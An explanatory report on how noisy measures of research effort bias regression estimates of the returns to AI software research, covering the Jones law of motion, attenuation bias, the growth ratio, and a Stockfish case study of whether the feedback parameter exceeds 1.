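# How noisy measures of research effort bias estimates of the returns to AI software research

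## The equation that is estimated, and what its feedback parameter decides

AI systems improve partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find better software, meaning training methods, model designs and code that reach the same result with less computation. The returns to AI software research are how much software progress additional research effort brings. Economists and AI forecasters estimate them by comparing a record of software progress with a record of research effort. They don't observe research effort directly, so they use a proxy series, such as a count of researchers, a count of publishing authors or a figure for computing power, and any such series contains errors.

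Those errors can bias the estimate as well as make it less precise. Random error in an explanatory variable tends to shrink its estimated effect toward zero, which is called attenuation bias. This matters here because the published estimates lie on both sides of a threshold. Above it, AI systems that had taken over AI research would make their own progress faster and faster, while below it progress would slow down even though machines did all the work.

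### Software efficiency and the effort behind it

Software efficiency, written $A$, measures how little computing power ("compute") it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that needed 100 units of compute last year needs 50 today, $A$ has doubled. Research effort, written $I$, is the true quantity of research input that drives $A$ upward. The usual link between them comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies; later authors carried it over to computer chips, crops, medicine and software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write this "Jones law of motion" as

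$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$, written $g_A$. Growth rates here are continuous, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ per year. The constant $\theta$ only sets the scale.

Both exponents describe elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one percent change in another, with everything else held fixed. The input elasticity $\lambda$ is the percentage rise in the growth rate of $A$ when research effort rises by one percent and $A$ is unchanged. It falls below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The difficulty exponent $\beta$ is the percentage fall in the growth rate when $A$ rises by one percent and effort is unchanged. A positive $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

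As an invented example, suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$, and $A$ currently grows at 0.60 per year. If research effort quadruples overnight, growth doubles to 1.20, because $4^{0.5} = 2$. If effort instead stays constant while $A$ quadruples, growth falls to about 0.34, because $4^{-0.4} \approx 0.57$. To keep growth at 0.60 while $A$ quadruples, effort would have to rise by a factor of $4^{0.4/0.5}$, or about 3.

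### Why the threshold is 1

The feedback parameter is the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, which economists also call the returns to research effort. It equals 1.25 in the example. To keep the growth rate of $A$ from falling, research effort must rise by $1/r$ percent for each 1 percent increase in $A$.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of compute stays fixed. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article that accompanies the 2024 survey, research effort in this case is simply $I = cA$, with $c$ the stock of compute. Better software lets the same chips do more research work. Putting this into the Jones law gives

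$$g_A = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

The sign of $\lambda - \beta$ determines whether progress accelerates. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, so that $r$ is above 1, every gain in $A$ raises the growth rate. If $r$ is below 1, every gain lowers it, and if $r$ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and $A$ grows exponentially. In the invented example, effort quadruples along with $A$, which is more than the threefold rise that steady growth requires, so the growth rate climbs from 0.60 to 0.69. If $\beta$ were 0.6, making $r = 0.83$, steady growth would require 5.3 times the effort, and the growth rate would fall to 0.52.

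In either case, the change can be slow at first. When $r$ is above 1, $A$ becomes infinite after $1/((\lambda-\beta)g_0)$ years, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. With the numbers above, that is about 17 years. In the variant with $r = 0.83$, the growth rate has halved by the same date. So $r$ determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, while the speed of the change depends on $g_0$ and on $\lambda - \beta$, which equals $\beta(r-1)$. Much faster acceleration is possible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that with $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

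If research also needs compute for experiments, and better software does little to reduce that need, the threshold for acceleration is higher. Epoch AI cautions that the simple model then overstates the case for acceleration.

Full automation is a strong assumption too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, relax it by multiplying $r$ by two further elasticities: the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to software efficiency. The equation $I = cA$ assumes that these two multiply to 1. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of all three factors exceeds 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and take $r$ to be about 1. One more index point would then have to raise research effort by 15 percent for acceleration to sustain itself. From the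 productivity gains that engineers at the AI company Anthropic report, they calculate an increase of roughly 9 percent per point, and they think even the reported gains are very likely too high.

That comparison depends heavily on $r$. Their figures imply that using an $r$ of about 1.8 instead of 1 would lower the requirement to the 9 percent they calculate. The published estimates of $r$ easily allow an error of that size.

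### Regression slopes and the two routes to r

The simplest way to fit the Jones law to data is a regression, which finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The line's slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the horizontal one. The variance of a series is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, so a series that hardly moves has a small variance. The covariance of two series is the average product of their distances from their own means, and it is positive when the two tend to be high at the same time. For example, the invented points (0, 0), (1, 0.4) and (2, 1.0) have a covariance of 1/3 and a horizontal variance of 2/3, so the slope is 0.5. When both variables are in logarithms, the slope is an elasticity.

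Taking logarithms turns the Jones law into a relation of just this kind:

$$\log g_A = \log\theta - \beta \log A + \lambda \log I$$

A regression of log growth on $\log A$ and $\log I$ therefore estimates $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, and dividing one by the other gives $r$. The slope on $\log I$ comes only from the variation in $\log I$ that is not linearly related to $\log A$, which matters a lot when $I$ is measured with error.

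Real data come at intervals, so Erdil and colleagues use the average growth of $A$ over each interval, the value of $A$ at its start, and the average effort within it. The approximation needs intervals short enough that effort varies little inside them. It also needs $A$ to rise in every interval, since zero or negative growth has no logarithm. They did not use the regression on US productivity because it fell between 1976 and 1983. The law has three unknowns, so determining them takes at least four dated values of $A$, even without noise.

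The exponents $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are also hard to estimate separately when effort and efficiency rise together, as they usually do. In the US data that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assembled for a 2020 study of research productivity, productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. By the rule of thumb in the 2024 survey, 67 annual observations with that correlation carry about as much information on the separate exponents as 3 uncorrelated ones would. The ratio $r$ is much less affected. If both series grew at perfectly constant rates, the regression could not separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$ at all, but it would still identify $r$.

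The growth ratio exploits this. It needs only an average growth rate of $A$ and an average growth rate of research effort, $g_I$. Differentiating the logarithmic form with respect to time gives

$$\frac{d \log g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_I - \beta g_A$$

If $A$ grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero and $r = g_A/g_I$. Economists call this situation a balanced growth path, and the ratio is exact only there, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Off the path, rearranging the same equation gives

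$$\frac{g_A}{g_I} = r - \frac{1}{\beta g_I}\,\frac{d \log g_A}{dt}$$

As long as effort is growing, the growth ratio overstates $r$ when progress is slowing down and understates it when progress is speeding up.

For Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, Erdil and colleagues report efficiency growth of 55 percent a year and input growth of 23 percent, a ratio of 2.4. Their full model, fitted to the whole series, gives only 0.83. The two estimates differ because $g_A$ is far from steady. With the fitted exponents ($\lambda = 0.39$, $\beta = 0.48$) and those growth rates, the Jones law implies that $g_A$ falls by roughly 17 percent a year. Erdil and colleagues also show that the ratio works well when effort rises continuously and $\lambda$ is large, so it may be unreliable when $\lambda$ is small.

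### The published estimates

For most of their 2024 figures, Erdil and colleagues used neither route in its pure form. For Stockfish and US productivity, they added random shocks to the Jones law and used maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. For four other fields, they had only an average rate of software progress over a period of years, so they used Bayesian updating, which starts from a broad range of plausible parameter values and narrows it using the data.

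These figures come from old data. The efficiency data cover 2012 to 2022 for computer vision and 2015 to 2019 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The data for SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) and linear programming (a standard optimisation technique) end in 2018. None of the six cases is about large language models.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published a newer set of estimates in 2025, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The most recent estimate comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which also compares earlier results. The Ho and Whitfill figures below come from that comparison. It gives their central values and ranges but not their proxies or methods, so the table leaves those cells empty.

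| Field | Source | Proxy for research effort | Method | r | Interval or error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Erdil and colleagues | Research spending divided by wages | Maximum likelihood | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming λ > 0 | Time series, 1948–2014 |
| Stockfish | Erdil and colleagues | Tests of proposed changes | Maximum likelihood | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Time series |
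| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Publishing authors | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) | Little more than two growth rates |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Publishing authors | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) | Little more than two growth rates |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Publishing authors | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) | Little more than two growth rates |
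| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Publishing authors | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) | Little more than two growth rates |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | – | – | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | – |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | – | – | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | – |
| AI training | Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and experimental compute | Growth ratio | About 1 | None given | Two growth rates |
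| AI, mainly the cost of running models | Tadepalli | Staff at leading AI companies | Growth ratio with simulated uncertainty | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) | Two growth rates |

Tadepalli lists two more results from 2025. Eth and Davidson put $r$ between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Houlden put it at 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The four Bayesian rows are less independent of the growth ratio than they look. Erdil and colleagues used a prior that put 90 percent probability on $r$ lying between 0.027 and 37.5, and they chose the remaining assumptions so that steady exponential growth in both series was the typical case. Updating on one observed rate of progress then moved the medians close to the plain growth ratios, which are 1.45, 1.66, 4.17 and 1.51 in the order of the table. The medians therefore mostly restate those ratios, although the intervals are a real improvement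 over a ratio alone.

The estimates in the table may partly reflect the method used to produce them. Both estimates from a time series lie below 1, and every central estimate known to rest on two growth rates lies at or above 1. Differences between the fields could explain this, since the time-series estimates cover only chess engines and national economies. But the growth ratio would have put Stockfish at 2.4, among the high estimates, so its low estimate is due to the method. For US productivity, the method made almost no difference (0.27 against 0.25). Epoch AI gives the Stockfish figure more weight than the four Bayesian ones because the Stockfish data are the best. The article also notes that the threshold of 1 applies only loosely to two of the other fields. The threshold argument concerns the cost of running automated researchers, but the computer vision figures measure the compute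 needed for training and the reinforcement learning figures measure the amount of experience needed.

Time series don't guarantee a clear answer either. A basic test of any proxy is whether $\lambda$ differs detectably from zero, which would show that the proxy is connected with progress. The US data fail this test with a p-value of 0.13, meaning that a connection at least this strong would appear about 13 percent of the time if $\lambda$ were zero. The Stockfish data pass, with a p-value of 0.004. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes research effort drove US productivity must do so on other grounds. The weak US result may be partly due to the proxy, since a poor enough measure of effort would show little connection with progress even if true effort mattered a great deal.

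The 2026 estimates of $r$ are so close to the threshold of 1 that small changes in their inputs can move them across it. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 per year by staff growth of 0.86, which gives about 1.07, and in the simulations $r$ exceeds 1 in 56 percent of draws. Tadepalli adds a second condition, on how fast AI systems become able to do new research tasks, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws. Uncertainty about software progress accounts for 45 percent of the variation in whether both hold, and uncertainty about the growth of research labour accounts for only 11 percent. The latter figure may understate the importance of measuring effort well, because the simulations vary labour growth only between 0.64 and 1.15 per year and assume that staff numbers are the right measure.

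Cunningham and colleagues get an $r$ of 1 by dividing $\ln 3$ by $\ln 3$, assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They acknowledge that this is rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how spending divides between staff and compute, and the compute OpenAI devotes to AI coding agents has recently grown much faster than either. The staff figures they cite range from a doubling to a tripling per year. If effort only doubled, the same rate of software progress would give an $r$ of 1.58.

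## How random error in the input flattens the estimated elasticity

The disagreement over whether staff numbers double or triple each year concerns the average growth of research effort. Errors in individual years also affect a regression in a predictable way, even if they cancel out on average and leave the growth rate unchanged. The effect is easiest to see when research effort is the only explanatory variable. Adding software efficiency as a second variable makes the problem much worse.

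### The classical error model

Write $x = \log I$ for the logarithm of true research effort and $x^*$ for the logarithm of the proxy. They differ by an error $u$:

$$x^* = x + u$$

Because these are logarithms, an error of 0.1 means the proxy is about 10 percent too high in that year. A headcount that always captures 40 percent of the researchers shifts the regression's intercept but leaves the slope unchanged. The bias comes from errors that vary, as when the count captures 40 percent in one year and 50 percent in the next.

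Most treatments then make the "classical" assumption about $u$. *Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) gives its usual form, in which errors in measuring a variable are uncorrelated with its true value, with the true values of the other variables in the model, and with any errors in measuring those variables. The derivation below also needs $u$ to be uncorrelated with the regression's own error, the part of software progress that the explanatory variables leave unexplained. These are strong assumptions, and Bound and colleagues often find that errors in survey data are negatively correlated with the true values. This section starts with the classical case because it has an exact answer.

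Suppose for now that the log growth rate of software efficiency, $y = \log g_A$, depends on research effort alone:

$$y = a + \lambda x + e$$

Here $e$ is the regression's own error, which is uncorrelated with $x$. An analyst who has only the proxy regresses $y$ on $x^*$ and gets a slope equal to the covariance of $x^*$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x^*$. The covariance is

$$\text{cov}(x+u,\; a+\lambda x+e) = \lambda\,\text{var}(x)$$

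because every term that involves $u$ or $e$ is zero under the assumptions. The variance is

$$\text{var}(x+u) = \text{var}(x) + \text{var}(u)$$

The error therefore leaves the covariance unchanged and makes the variance larger. As the number of observations grows, the estimated slope approaches

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{var}(x)}{\text{var}(x)+\text{var}(u)} = \kappa\lambda$$

The fraction $\kappa$ is the proxy's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true research effort. Wayne Fuller calls it the reliability ratio in his 1987 textbook *Measurement Error Models*, according to Ricottone's reading notes. It lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate has the right sign but is too close to zero. In *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, Hausman (2001) uses the term "iron law of econometrics" for the pattern that estimates are usually smaller than expected.

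Four invented observations show the effect. In every year, log growth is exactly $-3 + 0.5x$, so the true elasticity is 0.5.

| Year | True log effort | Error | Proxy | Log growth of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 3 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +1 | 7 | 0 |

True log effort has a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, so $\kappa$ is 4/5. The proxy has a covariance of 2 with log growth and a variance of 5, so the estimated slope is 0.4, which is 0.8 times the true elasticity of 0.5.

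The table also shows why the fitted line flattens. The highest proxy value comes from a year with a positive error, and the lowest from a year with a negative error. This is typical, since errors help push values toward the extremes. Between the lowest and highest values, the proxy rises by 6 while true effort rises by only 4. Log growth rises by 2 either way, so the line is flatter when fitted to the proxy.

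Error in the outcome is much less harmful. If the analyst measured effort perfectly but had noisy figures for $y$, the estimated slope would still be right on average, and Hausman notes that the only effect would be lower precision. Noise in measured software growth therefore does not flatten the estimate of $\lambda$ in this simple regression. It can cause bias once $\log A$ is an explanatory variable, because an error in $A$ then affects both sides of the equation. The rest of the derivation assumes that $A$ is measured without error.

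### Why more data of the same quality does not help

Collecting more data does not remove this bias. Suppose the analyst collects a thousand copies of the four observations above. The covariance is still 2, the variance is still 5 and the slope is still 0.4. If growth also varied for other reasons, as it does in real data, the extra observations would shrink the standard error, and the confidence interval would narrow around 0.4 until it excluded the true value of 0.5.

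Statisticians have long known this. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* shows that errors of observation lower the correlation between two variables, and that adding more observations cannot reduce this effect. (Error in either variable shrinks a correlation, but only error in the explanatory variable shrinks a slope.) The same chapter gives Charles Spearman's correction, which requires repeated measurements of each quantity.

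The warning holds only if the new observations are as poor as the old ones. *Embrace the Noise* (Dong and Millimet, 2023) studies samples in which only some of the observations contain error. If the share of bad observations tends to zero as the sample grows, the ordinary regression slope converges to the true value. For instance, 10 bad values out of 100 might become 100 out of 10,000. This could happen in a record of research effort whose early years are guesswork and whose later years come from audited payrolls, but not in a count of publishing authors, which measures effort imperfectly in every year.

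### Adding software efficiency to the regression

The Jones law has a second explanatory variable, the level of software efficiency:

$$y = a - \beta \log A + \lambda x + e$$

An analyst can estimate $\lambda$ from the proxy in two steps, first regressing the proxy on $\log A$ and keeping the residuals, then regressing $y$ on those residuals. This procedure, which econometricians call partialling out, gives exactly the same coefficient as the full regression. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, point out that the formulas for a single explanatory variable still apply after partialling out, provided the other variables contain no error. The variances in the formulas become variances of residuals.

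Research effort and software efficiency usually rise together, so partialling out $\log A$ removes much of the true variation in effort. All of the error remains, because it is unrelated to $\log A$ by assumption. The reliability of the remaining variation is therefore lower than $\kappa$.

Let $R^2$ be the share of the proxy's variance that moves with $\log A$, which is the squared correlation of the two. Now set the proxy's total variance to 1. The residuals have a variance of $1-R^2$, and the error accounts for $1-\kappa$ of it. True effort accounts for the rest, which is $\kappa-R^2$. The estimate of the input elasticity therefore approaches $m\lambda$, where

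$$m = \frac{\kappa - R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

Conditional reliability is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true effort after controlling for $\log A$. For example, suppose the proxy's overall reliability is $\kappa = 0.95$ and regressing it on $\log A$ gives $R^2 = 0.90$. Of the proxy's variance, 90 percent moves with $\log A$, 5 percent is independent variation in true effort and 5 percent is error. Only the last two parts help estimate $\lambda$. They are equally large, so the estimate is half the true value, even though the proxy is 95 percent reliable overall.

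The same formula can be written in terms of what is lost:

$$1 - m = \frac{1-\kappa}{1-R^2}$$

With $R^2 = 0.90$, the second variable multiplies the share lost to error by ten. If $\kappa$ equals $R^2$, the proxy contains no independent information about effort, and the estimate approaches zero whatever the true $\lambda$ is. Under the classical assumptions, $\kappa$ can't be lower than $R^2$, because random error can't create a correlation with $\log A$. The coefficient on $\log A$ also picks up some of the effect that the regression no longer attributes to effort, which biases $r$ too.

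This danger is easy to miss in a time series. Hausman observes that measurement error has little effect on the slope when the variables fit each other very closely, as they often do in time series. But he adds in a footnote that the relevant fit is the one left after partialling out the other variables, which can be far weaker.

### What this means for the US productivity data

The US productivity series is a good test case because its overlap is so large. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the working paper behind the 2020 study, estimates research effort from investment in "intellectual property products" in the national accounts. This is mostly research and development, but it also includes software, music, books and films. The paper divides this investment by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of researchers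 the money could have hired. Measured this way, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s.

The correlation of 0.974 between this series and productivity implies an $R^2$ of about 0.949, which leaves only about 5 percent of the proxy's variance for estimating $\lambda$. The table applies the formula for $m$ to three assumed reliabilities, because nobody has measured the real one. The second column shows the typical error in a single year's figure at each reliability, assuming the proxy rises steadily at the 5.15 percent a year that Erdil and colleagues report. At that rate, its logarithm has a variance of roughly 1 across the 67 years.

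| Assumed reliability κ | Typical error in one year's figure | Conditional reliability m | Share of λ lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.98 | 14% | 0.61 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 0.03 | 97% |

An error of 22 percent would hardly affect the long-run trend in a series that grows nearly thirtyfold over the period, but it would eliminate almost the entire estimated effect of effort. The difference between the first and last rows is also well within the range of reasonable disagreement about a measure that includes spending on films and uses male graduates' pay as a stand-in for researchers' wages. Some of those errors probably drift over the decades and so move with productivity, in which case they aren't classical and the formula for $m$ no longer holds.

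The strong correlation makes the estimated elasticity less precise and also worsens the attenuation caused by measurement error. The factor $1/(1-R^2)$, which is about 19 with these data, multiplies the loss from measurement error. A rule of thumb using the same factor puts the information in the 67 years of data at the equivalent of about 3 years. A longer series with the same correlation would improve the precision but would not remove the attenuation.

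The published estimates are imprecise. Erdil and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and $\beta$ at 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51. They also refitted the model to 100 bootstrap samples, which are artificial datasets that mimic the sampling variation in the original, and $\lambda$ was negative in 6 of them. They read this as a p-value of about 0.06 for a positive effect, compared with 0.13 from their likelihood-ratio test. Neither meets the conventional 0.05 threshold. The attenuation isn't visible in the output, because a standard error only measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample around its own biased average.

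Attenuation also affects how to interpret the failed test. If research effort has no effect, error in the proxy doesn't create one, since $m$ times zero is zero. A significant result would therefore still be good evidence that effort matters. But if effort does have an effect, the error multiplies the test statistic of an ordinary regression (the estimate divided by its standard error) by $\sqrt{m}$ or less. A p-value of 0.13 corresponds to a statistic of about 1.5. With $m = 0.61$, the same data with a perfect measure of effort would typically have given about 1.9, which is at the edge of significance. This is only a rough guide, since the published p-value comes from a maximum-likelihood fit. Still, an error of 14 percent in the proxy could account for most of the gap between the published p-value and 0.05.

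### Levels and year-to-year changes

Analysts often regress changes on changes instead of levels on levels. In panel data, which follow many firms or people over time, this removes fixed differences between them that could distort the estimate. In a single series, it keeps analysts from mistaking a shared trend for a causal relationship. But it also tends to remove a larger share of the true variation than of the error.

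The change in the proxy from one year to the next is the true change plus the difference between two errors. If the errors in different years are unrelated, the variance of that difference is $2\,\text{var}(u)$. The reliability of the changes is therefore

$$\kappa_\Delta = \frac{\text{var}(\Delta x)}{\text{var}(\Delta x) + 2\,\text{var}(u)}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the change in true log effort. Research effort usually changes smoothly, so its level varies a great deal over a decade while its growth rate varies little. Griliches and Hausman show that the more closely a variable's true value this year resembles its value last year, the worse the bias in changes becomes. They were trying to explain a common experience with panel data, in which estimates that rely on changes within each firm are often too low and statistically insignificant.

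In an invented series of eight annual figures, true log effort grows by an average of 0.85 a year, so effort slightly more than doubles annually. The growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each year's figure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. In levels, the steady trend alone has a variance of about 3.8, compared with 0.09 for the error, so the reliability is about 0.98. In changes, the trend is a constant and adds no variance. The true variance is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the error variance is $2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.18$, so the reliability is about 0.18. If the true elasticity were 0.5 and effort were the only explanatory variable, a regression in levels would give about 0.49 and a regression in changes would give about 0.09.

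The argument for using levels is weaker once $\log A$ enters the regression. The high reliability in levels comes almost entirely from the trend, and $\log A$ has a trend too. Suppose that $\log A$ rises along a nearly straight line and that the fluctuations in effort growth are independent from year to year. Partialling out $\log A$ then removes the trend from the proxy, leaving a true variance of about 0.02 and an error variance of about 0.07, so $m$ is about 0.23. The estimate from levels falls from 0.49 to about 0.11, hardly better than the estimate from changes. For the Jones law, the choice between levels and changes may matter less than whether effort ever departs from its trend by more than the typical error.

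True variation makes up a larger share of measured variation when changes are taken over longer periods. Over four years, the independent fluctuations in effort growth add up to a variance of 0.16. The error variance stays at 0.18, because a four-year change still contains only two errors. Reliability rises from 0.18 to 0.47, and the estimated elasticity rises from 0.09 to 0.24.

Griliches and Hausman use this pattern to recover the true slope. The covariance between outcome and proxy is free of the error, and the error adds the same 0.18 to the variance of the proxy's change at every length, so subtracting one length from another cancels it. In the example, with effort as the only explanatory variable, the covariance between the change in $y$ and the change in the proxy is 0.02 over one year and 0.08 over four. The variance of the proxy's change is 0.22 over one year and 0.34 over four.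 Dividing the difference in covariances by the difference in variances gives

$$\frac{0.08 - 0.02}{0.34 - 0.22} = 0.5$$

which is the true elasticity. They designed the method for panels with many firms, where it can estimate these variances well. With a single eight-year series, an analyst has seven one-year changes and only four overlapping four-year changes, so the result would be very noisy. The slope could also rise with the length of the period for a different reason. If research takes several years to produce better software, one-year changes will understate its effect even when the data are perfect.

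All of this assumes that the error in one year is unrelated to the error in the next. Persistent errors distort year-to-year changes less, because much of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one year from another. If neighbouring errors in the eight-year example had a correlation of 0.9, the error variance in one-year changes would fall from 0.18 to 0.018, and reliability would rise to 0.69. Griliches and Hausman describe how errors in a company's capital stock almost certainly persist. The stock is the sum of perhaps twenty years of investment, so two consecutive figures share nineteen of the same annual errors, and their total errors have a correlation of about 0.95. For economic data in general, they consider it safer to assume that the true values persist than that the errors do.

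Errors in research proxies could be persistent or temporary. A headcount that misses the same companies every year has persistent errors, while a publication count that depends on conference dates has errors that come and go. In *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989) compared workers' survey answers with better records and found that the bias was larger for changes in earnings than for levels, but not dramatically. The fall from 0.98 to 0.18 in the invented series is therefore not inevitable, and depends on how much of each year's error is new.

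## How input error reaches the feedback parameter

The feedback parameter $r$ is the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, and random error in the input changes the estimates of both. The estimate of $r$ can therefore come out too low if software progress was slowing down during the period, about right if it was steady, or too high if it was speeding up. If the error lowered only the estimate of $\lambda$, halving that estimate would also halve the estimate of $r$, and a published 0.8 could correspond to a true 1.6.

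### Why the estimate of β moves too

The derivation below is original to this report. It assumes classical error in the proxy, an accurate record of $A$, and a sample large enough that chance variation is negligible.

The input slope $\gamma$ is the slope from regressing log research effort on $\log A$. If effort rises by half a percent for every 1 percent rise in $A$, then $\gamma$ is 0.5. When effort and $A$ follow smooth trends, $\gamma$ is about $g_I/g_A$, so $1/\gamma$ is about the growth ratio $g_A/g_I$. The proxy gives the same $\gamma$ as true effort would, because its error is unrelated to $\log A$.

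Now consider the best linear prediction of true log effort $x$ from $\log A$ and the proxy $x^*$. Leaving out constants, $\log A$ alone predicts $\gamma \log A$. The proxy departs from that prediction by $x^* - \gamma\log A$, and a share $m$ of the variance of this departure is real, where $m$ is the conditional reliability. The best prediction is therefore

$$\gamma\log A + m\,(x^* - \gamma\log A) = m x^* + (1-m)\gamma\log A$$

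Putting this in place of $x$ in the Jones law, $y = a - \beta\log A + \lambda x + e$, gives

$$y = a - \left[\beta - \lambda\gamma(1-m)\right]\log A + m\lambda\, x^* + \text{error}$$

The remaining error is uncorrelated with both explanatory variables, so these are the coefficients that the regression approaches:

$$\hat\lambda \to m\lambda, \qquad \hat\beta \to \beta - \lambda\gamma(1-m)$$

When effort and efficiency rise together, $\hat\beta$ is too low. Years with a high $A$ are also years with a lot of research effort, some of which the proxy misses. The missed effort raises growth, and the regression attributes the increase to $\log A$. This hides part of the slowdown that comes from ideas getting harder to find.

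The bias in $\hat\beta$ is always $\gamma$ times the bias in $\hat\lambda$, so noise that lowers $\hat\lambda$ by 0.1 lowers $\hat\beta$ by $0.1\gamma$. This is because $\hat\beta - \gamma\hat\lambda$ equals $\beta - \gamma\lambda$ whatever the value of $m$. The difference is the rate at which log growth falls as $\log A$ rises. An analyst could find it without any data on effort, so noise in the proxy can't change it.

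Writing $\hat r$ for the regression's estimate $\hat\lambda/\hat\beta$ and solving for the true value gives

$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{m}{\hat r} + (1-m)\gamma$$

The true $1/r$ is a weighted average of $1/\hat r$ and $\gamma$, where $\hat r$ is the regression's estimate. If $\hat r$ is positive, the true $r$ lies between $\hat r$ and $1/\gamma$, which is roughly the growth ratio. The noisier the proxy, the closer the true $r$ is to the growth ratio.

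### When r comes out too low or too high

The table uses the exponents from the earlier invented example, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, so the true $r$ is 1.25 in every row. The proxy has a conditional reliability of 0.5.

| γ | 1/γ | Progress over the period | Estimated λ | Estimated β | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | Slowing down | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | Steady | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
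| 1.0 | 1.00 | Speeding up | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.67 |

The estimated $\lambda$ is half the true value in all three rows, but the estimated $r$ is too low in the first, correct in the second and too high in the third. In general, the regression understates $r$ when $\hat r$ is below $1/\gamma$, overstates it when $\hat r$ is above $1/\gamma$, and has no bias when the two are equal.

In the first row, this puts the estimate below 1 when the true value is above 1. An analyst would conclude that fully automated research would slow down, when it would accelerate. More noise would push $\hat r$ further toward zero. In the third row, more noise lowers $\hat\beta$ until it reaches zero at $m = 0.2$, where $\hat r$ is infinite. At lower values of $m$, $\hat\beta$ is negative, which would imply that ideas were getting easier to find.

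The steady case in the middle row may be the most relevant to AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical rate of algorithmic progress smooth and steady enough to make the growth ratio a reasonable benchmark. If so, a regression on the same history would give nearly the right $r$ even with a poor proxy. But its estimate of $\lambda - \beta$, which determines the speed of any acceleration, would still be wrong. In the middle row, the true difference is 0.10 and the estimated one is 0.05. With initial growth of 0.60 per year, the estimate implies that $A$ becomes infinite in 33 years instead of 17.

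The identity also gives a quick test for any published regression. If $\hat r$ and $1/\gamma$ are both below 1 or both above it, classical error in the proxy can't have put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. If they are on opposite sides, the answer depends on $m$, and the true $r$ equals 1 when

$$m = \frac{1-\gamma}{1/\hat r - \gamma}$$

### Stockfish, where noise could hide a value above 1

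In the Stockfish estimate, the two numbers fall on opposite sides. Erdil and colleagues measured the chess engine's efficiency by its Elo rating, a score of playing strength based on game results. Running an engine for longer also raises its rating, so they could convert each rating gain into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. In their conversion, a gain of about 99 Elo points corresponds to a doubling of $A$.

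The measure of research effort is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the distributed platform where developers try out proposed changes to the chess engine Stockfish. The data include daily figures for effort and 255 data points for efficiency, which are about two weeks apart on average. The efficiency series contains a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a small neural network.

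Erdil and colleagues estimate $\lambda = 0.392$ (standard error 0.079) and $\beta = 0.476$ (standard error 0.066), with a ratio $\lambda/\beta$ of 0.825. They also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. The full model gave the later data about 16 times the probability that a version with $\lambda$ fixed at zero did. They describe this advantage as slight, but it means the test counts carry some information about effort.

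The growth ratio of about 2.4 puts $\gamma$ at about 0.42. Since 0.825 is well below 2.4, random error in the test counts can only have made the estimate of $r$ too low. How much too low depends on $m$, and the value at which $r$ reaches 1 is

$$m = \frac{1-0.42}{1/0.825-0.42} \approx 0.73$$

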